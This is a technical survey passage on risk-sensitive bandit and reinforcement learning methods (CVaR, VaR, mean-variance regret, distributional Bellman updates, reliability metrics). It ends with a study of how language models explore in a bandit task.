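Cassel and colleagues develop the most general version of this second approach. Let F̂ be the empirical distribution of the T rewards in a run, so F̂(y) is the share of rewards that are at most y. A function U maps this distribution to a number, and the aim is to maximise E[U(F̂)]. The mean, CVaR, VaR, entropic risk and mean-variance all fit this form, as does the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean reward minus a target, divided by the standard deviation.

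As with Vakili and Zhao's mean-variance score, someone who knows every distribution may still do best by switching arms. Cassel and colleagues illustrate this with a run of two pulls and CVaR at a level below 0.5, where the score is simply the lower of the two rewards. Suppose arm A always pays 1, and arm B pays 0, 1 or 8 with equal probability. The best plan starts with B, and the second choice depends on the result:

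- After an 8, pull B again. The expected minimum is 3, compared with 1 for switching to A.
- After a 1, switch to A. This guarantees a minimum of 1, while B might pay 0.
- After a 0, the score is 0 whatever happens next.

This plan has an expected score of 1.33, whereas always pulling B gives 1.22 and always pulling A gives 1. Cassel and colleagues say the ideal policy starts with the arm with the highest mean, but this depends on the distributions. If B paid 0 or 2.2 with equal probability, it would have the higher mean, 1.1, but starting with B would give an expected score of at most 0.55, while pulling A twice would guarantee a score of 1.

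A learning policy cannot easily imitate an ideal policy that reacts to every reward. For most risk measures, however, the advantage of switching between arms disappears over long runs. Cassel and colleagues prove that playing a single arm is asymptotically best under two conditions.

The first is *stability*. As an arm's rewards accumulate, their empirical distribution must converge to the true one, and U must change continuously with the distribution. The score of a long run then depends only on the share of pulls that each arm received. CVaR is stable in this sense if the arms' lower tails have finite means.

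The second condition is *quasiconvexity*, which means that a mixture of distributions never scores above its best component. CVaR meets it. If some patients get the strong drug and others the mild one, the worst 5% of outcomes in the combined group cannot be better on average than the worst 5% on the better drug alone. Cassel and colleagues found no established risk measure that violates quasiconvexity, but they constructed an artificial one by adding the 10th and 90th percentiles. In their example, one arm gives a reward between 0 and 1 in 10% of pulls and between 5 and 50 otherwise, and the other always gives 5. Always pulling the first arm scores 46, and always pulling the second scores 10. A policy that pulls the second arm just often enough that fewer than 10% of all rewards fall between 0 and 1 scores 50 in the long run.

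### The U-UCB policy

For measures that meet somewhat stronger conditions, Cassel and colleagues propose U-UCB, which pulls every arm once and then picks the arm with the highest value of

U(F̂ᵢ) + 2b · max(√x, x^(q/2)), where x = γ ln t / (a Nᵢ).

Here F̂ᵢ is the empirical distribution of arm i's rewards and γ is a constant above 2. The constant a describes how quickly empirical distributions converge to the true ones. The constants b and q describe how sensitive U is to errors in the distribution, since an error of size e changes U by at most b(e + e^q). For CVaR, q is 2, so the bonus shrinks like 1/N at first and like 1/√N later. The policy therefore explores more early in the run than UCB does.

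Cassel and colleagues first replace the rewards the policy collected with the arms' true distributions, weighted by how often the policy pulled each arm. The resulting *proxy regret* has a bound with one term per arm, which for U-UCB is of order (ln T)/T. (They measure regret per pull, so multiplying by T gives the usual ln T.) They then bound the difference between the proxy and the actual score. In general, this difference is at most of order √(ln T / T), which dominates the total. If U is also smooth, meaning that small changes in the distribution have a nearly linear effect on it, the difference falls to order (ln T)/T, and the total is then of that order too.

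These are statements about growth rates, and the constants can be very large. For CVaR at α = 0.05, the formula in their proof makes b at least 1,220. Even an arm that received all 10,000 pulls would have a bonus above 70, although the CVaR of rewards between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1. With these constants, U-UCB would split the patients almost evenly between two drugs, whatever the results were.

A bound designed for rewards in a known range is much tighter. Torossian and colleagues use two such bounds for CVaR, and the simpler one is, up to the logarithm, 1/α times UCB's bonus for the mean. With 5,000 patients on each drug, it is about 0.61, compared with 0.03 for the mean. That is still wide enough to hide most differences between two drugs, because only one patient in twenty provides direct information about the worst 5%.

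### Why VaR needs extra conditions

CVaR achieves the faster rate if rewards have thin tails and the distribution function rises steadily through level α. VaR needs the distribution function to rise this way even for the slower rate. If the function is flat at level α, a tiny change in the share of low rewards can move the quantile from one end of the flat stretch to the other. This is why the 95th percentile of policy B jumped between 50 and 1,000.

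The condition has to hold for every mixture of the arms, because a policy that explores collects outcomes from a mixture. Suppose outcomes on one drug lie between 0 and 1, and outcomes on another lie between 5 and 6. Both distributions can be smooth. If a policy gives the first drug to 4.9% of patients, the 5th percentile of all outcomes is at least 5. If it gives the drug to 5.1%, the percentile is at most 1. VaR therefore doesn't reflect the harm to patients on the worse drug until they exceed 5% of the total, when the percentile suddenly falls by at least 4.

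Cassel and colleagues prove that a single arm is asymptotically best for VaR even without these conditions, so the only difficulty is how fast a run's score converges. They conjecture that VaR is never smooth in their sense, but that its rate is similar to CVaR's if the distribution functions are also twice continuously differentiable at the quantile. To test how much the conditions matter, they simulated problems with a single arm, where there is nothing to learn. For distributions that violated the conditions, the expected VaR or CVaR of the collected rewards approached its true value more slowly than (ln T)/T.

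### Thompson sampling for CVaR

U-UCB's guarantee leaves open whether another policy could do better by a constant factor. For expected regret, the Lai–Robbins bound answers this question, and *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* extends the bound to CVaR regret. Every policy that is consistent in terms of CVaR regret must satisfy

lim inf E[Nᵢ(T)] / ln T ≥ 1 / Kᵢ as T → ∞,

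where Kᵢ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from arm i's distribution to any distribution in the class with a CVaR of at least c⋆. The only change from the general bound for the mean is that the alternative must match the best arm's CVaR instead of its mean.

The same paper introduces two policies that attain this bound, including the constant, and describes them as the first to do so for CVaR. One of them, M-CVTS, is for rewards with a known, finite set of possible values. It uses Thompson sampling to draw probabilities for those values for each arm, then pulls the arm whose sampled distribution has the highest CVaR.

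B-CVTS is for continuous rewards with a known upper limit. At each step it does the following for every arm:

1. Take all the arm's past rewards and add one imaginary reward equal to the upper limit.
2. Draw random weights for these values, uniformly among all sets of non-negative weights that sum to 1.
3. Compute the CVaR of the weighted values.

The algorithm then pulls the arm with the highest result. The random weights stand in for posterior uncertainty and vary a lot when an arm has few rewards. The imaginary reward gives an arm whose first rewards were low by chance an opportunity to be tried again.

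The paper compares the policies in an agricultural simulator, where each arm is a planting date for maize and the reward is the yield. A farmer who depends on one harvest has good reason to care about bad years. Both Thompson sampling policies had lower CVaR regret than U-UCB and CVaR-UCB, which computes the CVaR of an optimistic version of the empirical distribution. The paper attributes the difference to the loose confidence bounds in the UCB methods.

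### CVaR regret can have a heavy tail too

A policy with low expected CVaR regret will usually learn to avoid the strong drug, but rare runs can still go badly wrong.

When rewards are Gaussian with a known, common variance, the CVaR of each arm at α = 0.05 is its mean minus 2.06 standard deviations. The amount subtracted is the same for every arm, so the gaps in CVaR equal the gaps in the mean. CVaR regret therefore equals ordinary regret in every run and has the same lower bound. A policy that attains this bound on this class is an optimized policy in Fan and Glynn's sense, so by their theorem its regret has a heavy tail, even though its objective is risk-averse.

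This argument applies only where the two regrets coincide, but an unlucky start can mislead a CVaR policy on other problems too. Suppose the mild drug also kills 1% of patients, while the strong one still kills 3%. After 20 patients on each, the estimate of each drug's CVaR at α = 0.05 is its worst outcome. There is about a 10% chance that the mild drug has caused at least one death and the strong drug none. The estimates then favour the wrong drug. Further exploration usually corrects this, but a policy that explores as little as the lower bound allows will sometimes take a very long time to do so.

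A larger exploration bonus does give some protection. The guarantee for MV-LCB holds with probability at least 1 − 6TKδ, where K is the number of arms. With two arms, 10,000 pulls and δ = 1/T², it fails in at most 0.12% of runs. Setting δ = 1/T³ lowers this bound to about one run in eight million, but the main term of the regret bound rises by half. A policy that maximises the mean could get the same protection through its choice of δ, and this choice requires knowing T in advance. *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* cites an earlier proof, for ordinary regret, that no any-time policy can combine a small expected regret with an exponentially decaying tail.

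### One pull or many

Scoring single rewards makes most sense when each reward goes to a different person. A patient who dies gains nothing from another patient's recovery, so it is reasonable to look at the distribution of outcomes for one patient. By contrast, an investor who collects every reward can offset bad days with good ones.

Yu and Nikolova show that the safer arm for one pull can be the riskier arm for two. For example, two arms might have normally distributed rewards, with a mean of 1.645 and a standard deviation of 1 for arm 1, and a mean of 3.19 and a standard deviation of 2 for arm 2. The 5th percentile of a normal distribution is its mean minus 1.645 standard deviations, so for a single pull it is 0 for arm 1 and −0.10 for arm 2, which makes arm 1 slightly safer. For the total of two pulls, it is 0.96 for arm 1 and 1.73 for arm 2. The order changes because the mean of the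 total grows in proportion to the number of pulls, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root. An investor who ranked these arms by the risk of a single pull would keep choosing arm 1, even though arm 2 has the better 5th percentile of total reward over two or more pulls.

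## Quantiles of a policy's total reward

An investor who keeps every gain and loss cares about the total at the end of the run. That total depends on the luck of each reward and on which arms the policy chose, and those choices depend on earlier luck. Write S(T) for the total reward in one run and W(T) for the reward noise, which has mean zero. Then

S(T) = μ⋆T − R(T) + W(T).

The VaR of the total at α = 0.05 is the 5th percentile of S(T).

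Judging policies by a quantile of total reward can reverse a ranking based on the risk to one patient. The mild drug has a better per-patient CVaR than the strong one, which kills 3% of patients. But in a trial of 10,000 patients, the 5th percentile of total years gained is about 35,200 for the strong drug and 30,000 for the mild one. The strong drug has the better 5th percentile in any trial of more than about 500 patients, because other patients' gains offset the deaths in the total.

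### Regret in the VaR of the total

*Mean-variance and value at risk in multi-armed bandit problems* (Vakili and Zhao, 2015) develops policies for the value at risk (VaR) of total reward. Regret here is how far a policy's VaR falls short of what someone who knew the arms' reward distributions could achieve. *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem Under the Mean-Variance Setting* (Hu, Charpentier and colleagues, 2022) gives the regret rate as f(T) ln T over a run of T pulls, or f(T) ln T / T per pull, where f is a positive function that increases without limit.

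MV-DSEE, a policy in Vakili and Zhao's 2016 paper on mean-variance, has the same rate, and its design shows where the factor f(T) comes from. It reserves about f(T) ln T pulls for trying all the arms in rotation and otherwise plays the arm with the best record. A constant times ln T would be enough if the constant were large enough for the gap between the arms, but the policy doesn't know the gap. It therefore uses f(T), which grows without limit and eventually exceeds whatever constant is needed.

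The rate for total reward is only an upper bound. *Decision Variance in Risk-Averse Online Learning* (Vakili, Boukouvalas and Zhao, 2018) describes the matching lower bounds as open, so it was not known how close the 2015 policies came to the best achievable rate.

### How much of the VaR is noise

Regret can be of order f(T) ln T even though the noise in total reward is of order √T, because someone who knows the best arm faces the same noise, so it cancels when the two VaRs are compared.

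For two arms with Gaussian rewards of variance 1, a gap of 0.5 and T = 10,000, the long-run formula for UCB and Thompson sampling, (2/Δ) ln T, gives a typical regret of about 37. The noise in the total reward has a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100, so the 5th percentile is about 165 below the mean. That percentile is about μ⋆T − 165 for a policy that always pulls the best arm and about μ⋆T − 202 for the learning policy. The difference is the typical regret of 37, so in this example the VaR adds almost no information beyond expected regret.

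The 5th percentile could add information to the mean if the policy sometimes failed completely. Suppose that in a share p of runs the policy always pulls the wrong arm and has a regret of 5,000, while the other runs have an ordinary regret of 37. The table shows how these failures affect the mean and the 5th percentile.

| Share of failed runs | Fall in expected total reward | Distance of the 5th percentile below the mean of ordinary runs |
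|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 165 |
| 1% | 50 | 175 |
| 4% | 199 | 231 |
| 6% | 298 | about 4,870 |

When fewer than 5% of runs fail, the failures lower the mean by more than they lower the 5th percentile. A 5% VaR of total reward therefore mostly measures reward noise unless failed runs are common. By Markov's inequality, they can't be common for a policy with low expected regret. If expected regret is 37, at most 0.74% of runs can have a regret of 5,000, and failures at that rate lower the 5th percentile by only about 7.

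A longer horizon makes the noise more dominant. With a million pulls, typical regret rises to about 55, while the 5th percentile of total reward falls to about 1,645 below the mean. Regret leaves the noise out, so it is more useful for judging how often a policy fails.

### Three kinds of variance

Variance raises the same question of what to include. Researchers have defined the mean-variance of a run in three ways, which differ in the variation they count:

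- **Within a run.** Vakili and Zhao's 2016 paper uses E[Σₜ (Xₜ − X̄)²], where Xₜ is the reward at time t and X̄ is the average reward in that run. This suits an investor who dislikes fluctuations along the way.
- **At each pull.** Vakili and colleagues use Σₜ Var(Xₜ), the variance of the reward at each time over repetitions of the run, added up. They have in mind clinical trials in which doctors must control the risk to each patient.
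- **In the total.** The 2015 paper uses Var(Σₜ Xₜ), which suits someone saving for retirement.

Each definition then subtracts a multiple of expected total reward. The variance terms can differ greatly, even when no arm is risky. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0, the other always gives 1, and three policies choose between them without using past results. The first alternates between the arms, the second flips a coin at the start and keeps the chosen arm throughout, and the third flips a new coin for every pull. All three have an expected total reward of 5,000 over 10,000 pulls.

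| Policy | Variance within a run | Variance at each pull, summed | Variance of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| One coin flip for the whole run | 0 | 2,500 | 25,000,000 |
| A new coin flip for every pull | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The reward of the policy with one coin flip doesn't vary within a run, but its total is either 0 or 10,000. It is therefore the safest of the three policies when risk is measured by variation within a run, but by far the riskiest when risk is measured on the total. A learning policy that settles on an arm after a few lucky or unlucky results is somewhat similar.

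For a fixed problem, the per-pull and within-run measures both have a regret rate of ln T. The definitions lead to different rates in the worst case, where expected regret can be kept to order √T but the within-run rate is T^(2/3).

The rate is higher because exploration adds substantial regret even when the arms' scores are nearly equal. Under the within-run measure, each pull of an inferior arm adds roughly the difference in scores plus the squared difference in means. Suppose the means differ by 1 but the scores differ by only T^(−1/3). Telling which score is better takes about T^(2/3) pulls, each adding about 1 to the regret. A policy that skips this exploration may settle on the wrong arm and lose T^(−1/3) on each of T pulls, also totaling T^(2/3). Under expected regret, exploring two nearly equal arms adds almost nothing per pull. MV-DSEE achieves the T^(2/3) rate when it explores for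 that many pulls.

### Decision variance

For the per-pull measure, Vakili and colleagues derive an exact formula for regret. With two arms it is

(difference in scores) × E[N₂(T)] + Δ² Σₜ pₜ(1 − pₜ),

where arm 2 has the worse score, Δ is the difference in means and pₜ is the probability that the policy pulls arm 2 at time t. They call the second term *decision variance*. It is zero if the choice at each time is the same in every repetition of the run, and largest if the choice is as unpredictable as a coin flip.

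Some policies test both arms for a while and then commit to the one with the better estimated score. If the true scores are almost equal, such a policy will commit to each arm in about half of all runs. Choosing the wrong arm adds almost nothing to the first term, but the second term grows by Δ²/4 with every later pull. With Δ = 1 and 10,000 pulls, the regret is about 2,500. On a fixed problem this growth eventually slows, because the policy learns which arm is better and pₜ falls towards zero. But for any horizon T, there are arms with scores too close to distinguish in time, so the policy's worst-case regret grows in proportion to T.

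Vakili and colleagues state this linear lower bound for every policy, even one that sees the rewards of all the arms after each choice, which appears too strong. The measure depends only on how predictable the choice is at each separate time, so a learner could follow a fixed timetable that at some times requires arm 2's estimated score to be better by a margin of up to w, and at others accepts a score that is worse by up to w. For any pair of arms, the choice would then be nearly certain at most times, though sometimes slightly wrong. If the learner sees every arm's rewards, the difference in means is bounded, and w is of order T^(−1/4), then both terms are of order T^(3/4), up to a logarithmic factor. The linear rate does hold for the policies that Vakili and colleagues analyse, which have no such timetable.

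That loophole also shows that the per-pull measure is odd, because switching arms on a timetable makes each choice more predictable without helping a patient who is treated on a day scheduled for the worse drug.

### Equal regret but different spread

In the Gaussian example, both arms had the same variance, so no policy could reduce the noise. When the variances differ, a policy's choices affect the spread of its total reward even if they don't affect regret.

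The simplest case is a choice between a sure 0 and a fair bet that pays +1 or −1. Both arms have a mean of 0, so every policy has zero regret in every run. Over 10,000 pulls, always taking the sure 0 totals exactly 0. The 5th percentile of the total is about −165 for always betting and about −116 for dividing the pulls evenly. These differences matter to anyone who cares about the spread of the total, but no measure based on regret can distinguish the policies.

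Some learning algorithms favour the sure option although nobody designed them to avoid risk. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, study ε-greedy, which usually pulls the arm with the higher average reward so far but picks an arm at random with a small probability ε. They prove that if ε shrinks towards zero slowly enough, the probability of choosing the arm that always pays 0 approaches 1. Their proof is for bets with a continuous, symmetric distribution, and they state that the result also holds for bets of ±1.

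This happens because the policy collects less data after bad luck. Suppose ε = 0.02. While the bet's total so far is above zero, the policy bets in 99% of rounds, so a run of losses soon brings the total back down. Once the total is below zero, the policy bets in only 1% of rounds. Recovering takes as many winning bets as it would at the 99% rate, but about 99 times as many rounds. At any given time, the bet is therefore much more likely to look bad than good.

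This behaviour limits losses. With ε fixed at 0.02, a standard random-walk approximation puts the 5th percentile of total reward after 10,000 rounds at about −19, compared with −165 for always betting. The policy also keeps part of the upside, with a 95th percentile of about +60, because it continues betting in runs where the bet has done well.

An investor might welcome this preference, but it is a side effect of how the algorithm estimates rewards, and it can lead the algorithm to choose the worse arm. In one of Haupt and Narayanan's simulations, the risky arm gave rewards between −1 and 1.2, with a mean of 0.1, and the alternative was still a sure 0. The policy preferred the sure option for a long time even though the risky arm was better. Haupt and Narayanan warn that a lender using such an algorithm could turn away applicants from groups with more variable credit records, even if those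 applicants were just as likely to repay.

They propose two corrections. One adds a bonus for uncertainty, as UCB does, and makes the policy choose equally often among any number of arms that share the highest mean. The other divides each reward by the square root of the probability with which the policy chose that arm, so a bet made with probability 0.01 counts ten times as much. Betting a hundredth as often with steps ten times as large gives the same variance per round as betting every time, so the bet's total no longer gets stuck below zero. They prove that this second correction works when one arm always gives 0 and the other is risky with mean 0, provided the policy explores enough, but it failed in a simulation with a third arm. Dividing by the probability itself, the usual way to remove bias from such estimates, overcorrected in their simulations and made the policy prefer risk.

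Restoring neutrality is good for the lender but not necessarily for the investor. Someone who wants a safe total could instead choose a policy that deliberately accounts for the spread, and state that they are willing to give up expected reward for that safety.

### Uncertainty about the problem itself

So far the arms' distributions have been fixed, and only the rewards and the policy's choices have varied between runs. A doctor reading the results of a finished trial, by contrast, knows the data but is uncertain which drug is better.

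*Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2024) defines risk in offline bandits using a prior over the arms' mean rewards, updated with the data. The regret of a choice is the best arm's mean reward minus the choice's mean reward, and it is uncertain because the means are. The paper minimises the value at risk (VaR) of this regret under the posterior.

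A common approach to choosing from existing data is to pick the arm with the highest lower confidence bound, which is its estimated mean minus a penalty for uncertainty. Petrik and colleagues show that this can be a poor way to limit regret. For example, suppose an old drug is known to have a value of 0, and the value of a new drug has a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1:

| Choice | 5th percentile of value | 95th percentile of regret |
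|---|---|---|
| Old drug | 0 | 2.64 |
| New drug | −0.64 | 0.64 |

A doctor who wants to guard against a low value should choose the old drug, but its regret is large whenever the new drug turns out to be good, so a doctor who wants to guard against missing a much better treatment should choose the new one. The lower confidence bound is right for the first aim, as Petrik and colleagues acknowledge, but not for the second.

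Their algorithm, BRMOB, can also recommend a random mixture of arms. When the updated distribution is normal, the difference in mean reward between any one arm a and the mixture π is also normal, with some mean mₐ and standard deviation sₐ. The mixture's regret is the largest of these differences. With k arms, its VaR at level α is at most

maxₐ [mₐ + sₐ √(2 ln(k/α))].

BRMOB finds the mixture that minimises the smaller of this bound and a similar one based on the number of unknown parameters. It can then tighten the first bound by allotting more of the error probability to some arms than to others.

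Mixing helps because it limits the loss if either arm proves to be much better. Suppose two drugs have independent values, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The 95th percentile of regret is 2.33 for choosing either drug alone and 1.39 for an equal mixture. In tests on synthetic problems with up to 100 arms, BRMOB had lower regret than picking the arm with the highest estimated mean, which did better than a method based on lower confidence bounds. BRMOB's advantage was largest when the data left a lot of uncertainty, and it had the most difficulty when there were many more arms than unknown parameters.

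Mixing helps only if we average over the coin flip that selects the drug. Averaging makes sense if doctors will treat many patients and can give each drug to half of them. If they will treat only one patient, the coin flip is part of the risk, because that patient gets the better drug with probability one half and otherwise loses the full difference between the drugs. Including the coin flip brings the 95th percentile of regret back to 2.33, the same as for choosing one drug outright.

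### Separating an unlucky sample from an unlucky outcome

Someone evaluating a method before collecting data faces two sources of bad luck. The data may lead to a poor choice, or a good choice may have a bad outcome. Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, combine the two. They imagine using the same method many times, each time with a new training sample and one later outcome, and compute the CVaR of all the resulting losses. The excess over the CVaR of the best fixed action has two parts:

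- *Post-sample regret* is the average amount by which the CVaR of the chosen action exceeds that of the best action. This is the cost of choosing badly.
- The *sample-risk premium* is the CVaR of the combined losses minus the average CVaR of the chosen actions.

For expected loss, the premium is always zero because an average of averages is the overall average. For CVaR, it can be positive even if the method never makes a bad choice. In Besbes and Rieger's example, action 0 always has a loss of 1, while action 1 has a loss of 2 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.5, both have a CVaR of 1. The method chooses action 0 if the first observation in its training sample is the bad outcome for action 1, and action 1 otherwise.

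Over many uses of the method, the loss is 2 in 3/16 of cases, 1 in 4/16 and 0 in 9/16. The worst half of these cases consists of all the losses of 2, all the losses of 1 and another 1/16 with no loss. Its average is

(3/16 × 2 + 4/16 × 1 + 1/16 × 0) / (1/2) = 5/4.

Both actions are optimal, so post-sample regret is zero and the entire excess of 1/4 is premium. When the actions are assessed separately, the worst half of action 1's cases must include some with no loss, while the worst half of action 0's cases leaves out half of that action's losses of 1. Pooling the cases replaces some of the zero losses with losses of 1 that were left out.

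The premium can be large in more realistic problems. Besbes and Rieger analyse a shop that orders stock before it knows demand. Suppose each unit costs 50 cents and sells for a dollar, demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,000 units, and the shop wants to maximise its CVaR, here the average profit in the worst 10% of cases. A shop that knew this distribution would order 50 units and achieve a CVaR of $12.50. A shop that has seen 110 days of demand, and orders the quantity that would have had the best CVaR on those days, achieves only about $2.70. Poor orders account for about $2.30 of the difference and the premium for about $7.40, or 76%. With 1,630 days of data, both losses are smaller, but the premium's share rises to 95%. Its share is between about 74% and 97% in all their numerical examples.

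Whether the premium is a real disadvantage depends on who bears the losses and when they assess the risk. A retailer who uses the method for thousands of products can pool the results, and the CVaR of the pool describes its worst individual outcomes. Someone who uses the method once will know which action it chose before the outcome arrives. In the two-action example, both actions have a CVaR of 1, so that person then has no reason to prefer the other action.

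## Reporting the whole distribution of returns

Each measure so far reduces a policy's results to one number, which leaves something out. The alternative is to learn and report the whole distribution. Most work of this kind comes from reinforcement learning, which extends the bandit problem by adding a *state* that the learner's actions can change. A doctor who treats one patient for a year faces such a problem, because today's drug affects the patient's condition next month, which affects how well each drug will work then. A bandit is the special case with a single state. The *return* is the total reward from one episode, such as one patient's year of treatment, often with later rewards given less weight.

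### The distributional Bellman equation

Standard algorithms estimate Q(x, a), the expected return from taking action a in state x and then following a given policy. Bellman's equation splits it into the next reward and everything after that:

Q(x, a) = E[R(x, a)] + γ E[Q(X′, A′)].

Here X′ and A′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount factor below 1. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, argued that algorithms should learn the random return Z itself, which obeys a similar equation:

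Z(x, a) ≗ R(x, a) + γ Z(X′, A′),

where ≗ means that the two sides have the same distribution. To sample from the right-hand side, draw a reward, a next state and a next action, then draw a return from that point on, discount it and add it to the reward. The idea is almost as old as Bellman's equation, but earlier researchers had mostly used it for particular purposes such as avoiding risk.

For a fixed policy, repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any first guess converges to the true distribution. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ, where the error is the average absolute difference between matching quantiles (the Wasserstein distance).

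This can fail when the learner is also improving its policy. Suppose one action always pays 0 and another pays 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability, so the second is better by 0.01 on average. If the learner underestimates the second action's mean by 0.02, it will switch to the first. For the preceding state, it will then predict a certain return of 0 instead of an even chance of about 1 or −1. The predicted mean is off by only 0.01, even though each possible return is off by about 1. When two actions have nearly equal means but very different risks, a tiny error in the estimated means can determine which distribution the learner reports.

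### Storing a distribution as quantiles

A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution exactly. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) approximates it with N numbers, each representing 1/N of the probability. The i-th number estimates the quantile at level (2i − 1)/(2N). With four numbers, the levels are 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%. C51, an earlier algorithm by Bellemare and colleagues, instead learns probabilities for a fixed grid of possible returns, so its designer has to choose the range of returns in advance.

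Suppose the four estimates for one state are 1, 3, 6 and 8. The learner receives a reward of 2 and moves to a state whose estimates are 0, 4, 6 and 10. With γ = 0.5, the new information suggests returns of 2 + 0.5 × (0, 4, 6, 10), or 2, 4, 5 and 7. The learner then adjusts each estimate by

step size × (quantile level − share of the suggested returns below the estimate).

With a step size of 1, this gives:

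| Quantile level | Old estimate | Share of suggested returns below it | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 1 | 0% | 1.125 |
| 37.5% | 3 | 25% | 3.125 |
| 62.5% | 6 | 75% | 5.875 |
| 87.5% | 8 | 100% | 7.875 |

The old estimates and the suggested returns both average 4.5, so an algorithm that stored only the mean would not change its estimate at this step. The quantile version reduces the spread of its estimates, which was too large. If the same suggested returns kept arriving and the step size shrank over time, the estimates would settle at 2, 4, 5 and 7.

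On a set of Atari games, Dabney and colleagues' algorithm had a median score 33% higher than C51's. Both algorithms choose the action with the highest *mean* return, so the result is evidence that predicting the distribution helps an algorithm learn, but it doesn't show that doing so makes the policy more cautious.

*Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Peng and Zhang, 2026) describes quantile methods as a standard approach and proves that, for a fixed number of quantiles, the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. But a small set of quantiles can miss rare disasters however much data there is. For example, the strong drug adds 5 years for 97% of patients and takes 40 years from each of the other 3%. With four quantiles, all four estimates would be 5, and the drug would look safe. The deaths first appear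 with 17 quantiles, when the lowest quantile level falls below 3%. That one estimate of −40 stands for about 6% of patients, twice the true share, which lowers the drug's apparent mean from 3.65 years to 2.35.

### Episodes and training runs

The distribution in Bellman's equation describes the returns from one fixed policy. Training adds another source of randomness, because the same algorithm can produce a good policy in one run and a bad one in the next.

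Suppose an algorithm trains 20 policies. In one scenario, 19 of them score 100 in every episode and the last always scores 0. In another, all 20 policies score 100 in 95% of episodes and 0 in the rest. The pooled scores have the same distribution in both scenarios, but the developer should respond differently. In the first, the developer can find the bad policy with a few test episodes and discard it before anyone uses it. In the second, every policy fails equally often, so choosing between them doesn't help.

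A bandit policy collects reward while it learns, so its regret distribution is more like a distribution over training runs. Nobody can discard a bad run before it does harm. In a clinical trial, for example, many patients may already have received the wrong drug by the time doctors notice that the run has gone badly.

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposes separate measures for each kind of variation. It measures spread by the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) and risk by CVaR.

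| What varies | Spread | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Time within a training run | Interquartile range of changes in performance | CVaR of changes between evaluations, and of drops from the best performance so far |
| Training runs | Interquartile range across runs | CVaR of final performance across runs |
| Episodes of a trained policy | Interquartile range across episodes | CVaR across episodes |

They tested five algorithms on simulated robot-control tasks, training each one 30 times per task. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance and were about equal, but SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training. After training, both did relatively poorly on reliability. On 60 Atari games, the algorithm Rainbow had a significantly better median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures.

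These comparisons use each algorithm's average rank across tasks, which shows their order but not how much they differ. An algorithm that ranks last on risk might have a tail that is slightly worse than the others' or much worse.

*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) adapts these measures to study how the choice of reward function affects the reliability of training. It reports variation over time and across training runs, as well as the CVaR of a trained policy's episodes.

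### Performance profiles

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, show how misleading a single summary score can be. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, for which most published results came from three or five runs. The median score varied so much between small sets of runs that a reliable comparison would need about 50 to 100 runs. Some published comparisons also scored the algorithms by different rules. The algorithm CURL appeared to beat DER partly because its score was based on the maximum during training instead of the final performance. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its results were far above those published for CURL.

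They recommend plotting a *performance profile*, which gives the share of runs that score above each possible threshold:

F̂(y) = (number of runs, over all tasks, with a score above y) / (total number of runs).

Researchers rescale scores so that different games can be compared, with 0 for random play and 1 for an average human. If one algorithm's curve is higher everywhere, it is better at every threshold. But the curves often cross. In one comparison, IQN is ahead of Rainbow at thresholds above 2 and behind it below 2, so the better algorithm depends on which scores matter.

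Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean* as a single-number summary. It drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It needs far fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement, but it is a poor choice for anyone worried about rare failures, because an algorithm that fails completely in a fifth of its runs can have the same interquartile mean as one that never fails.

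The profile includes those failures but doesn't show how they are spread across tasks, because it pools the scores from all of them. If 5% of scores are near zero, the algorithm might fail every time on one task in twenty, or once in twenty runs on every task. Plotting a separate profile for each task would distinguish these cases.

### Bandit tests of language models

Average reward can also hide failed runs in a plain bandit problem. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on such a problem in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* Each prompt described five buttons and listed the results of earlier presses, and the model chose which button to press next. The best button paid 1 with probability 0.6, and each of the others paid 1 with probability 0.4. The table shows results for runs of 100 presses, with rewards rescaled so that the average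 score is 0 for always pressing an inferior button and 1 for always pressing the best one. The "Greedy" policy always picks the button with the best record so far.

| Policy | Number of runs | Median reward | Runs that never chose the best button in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 10 | 0.63 | 50% |
| UCB | 1,000 | 0.55 | 2% |
| Thompson sampling | 1,000 | 0.47 | 1% |
| Greedy | 1,000 | 0.40 | 48% |

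GPT-4 had the highest median reward even though it abandoned the best button in half of its runs. In other runs it happened to settle on that button early and kept pressing it, while UCB spent many of its 100 presses exploring. The reward from a single run is also very noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 on this scale. The failure count is much clearer evidence, because if GPT-4's true failure rate had been UCB's 2%, the chance of five or more failures in ten runs would have been about one in a million.

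In longer runs, the difference also shows up in the average reward. With 500 presses, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button early in more than 60% of runs, and its average reward was well below that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

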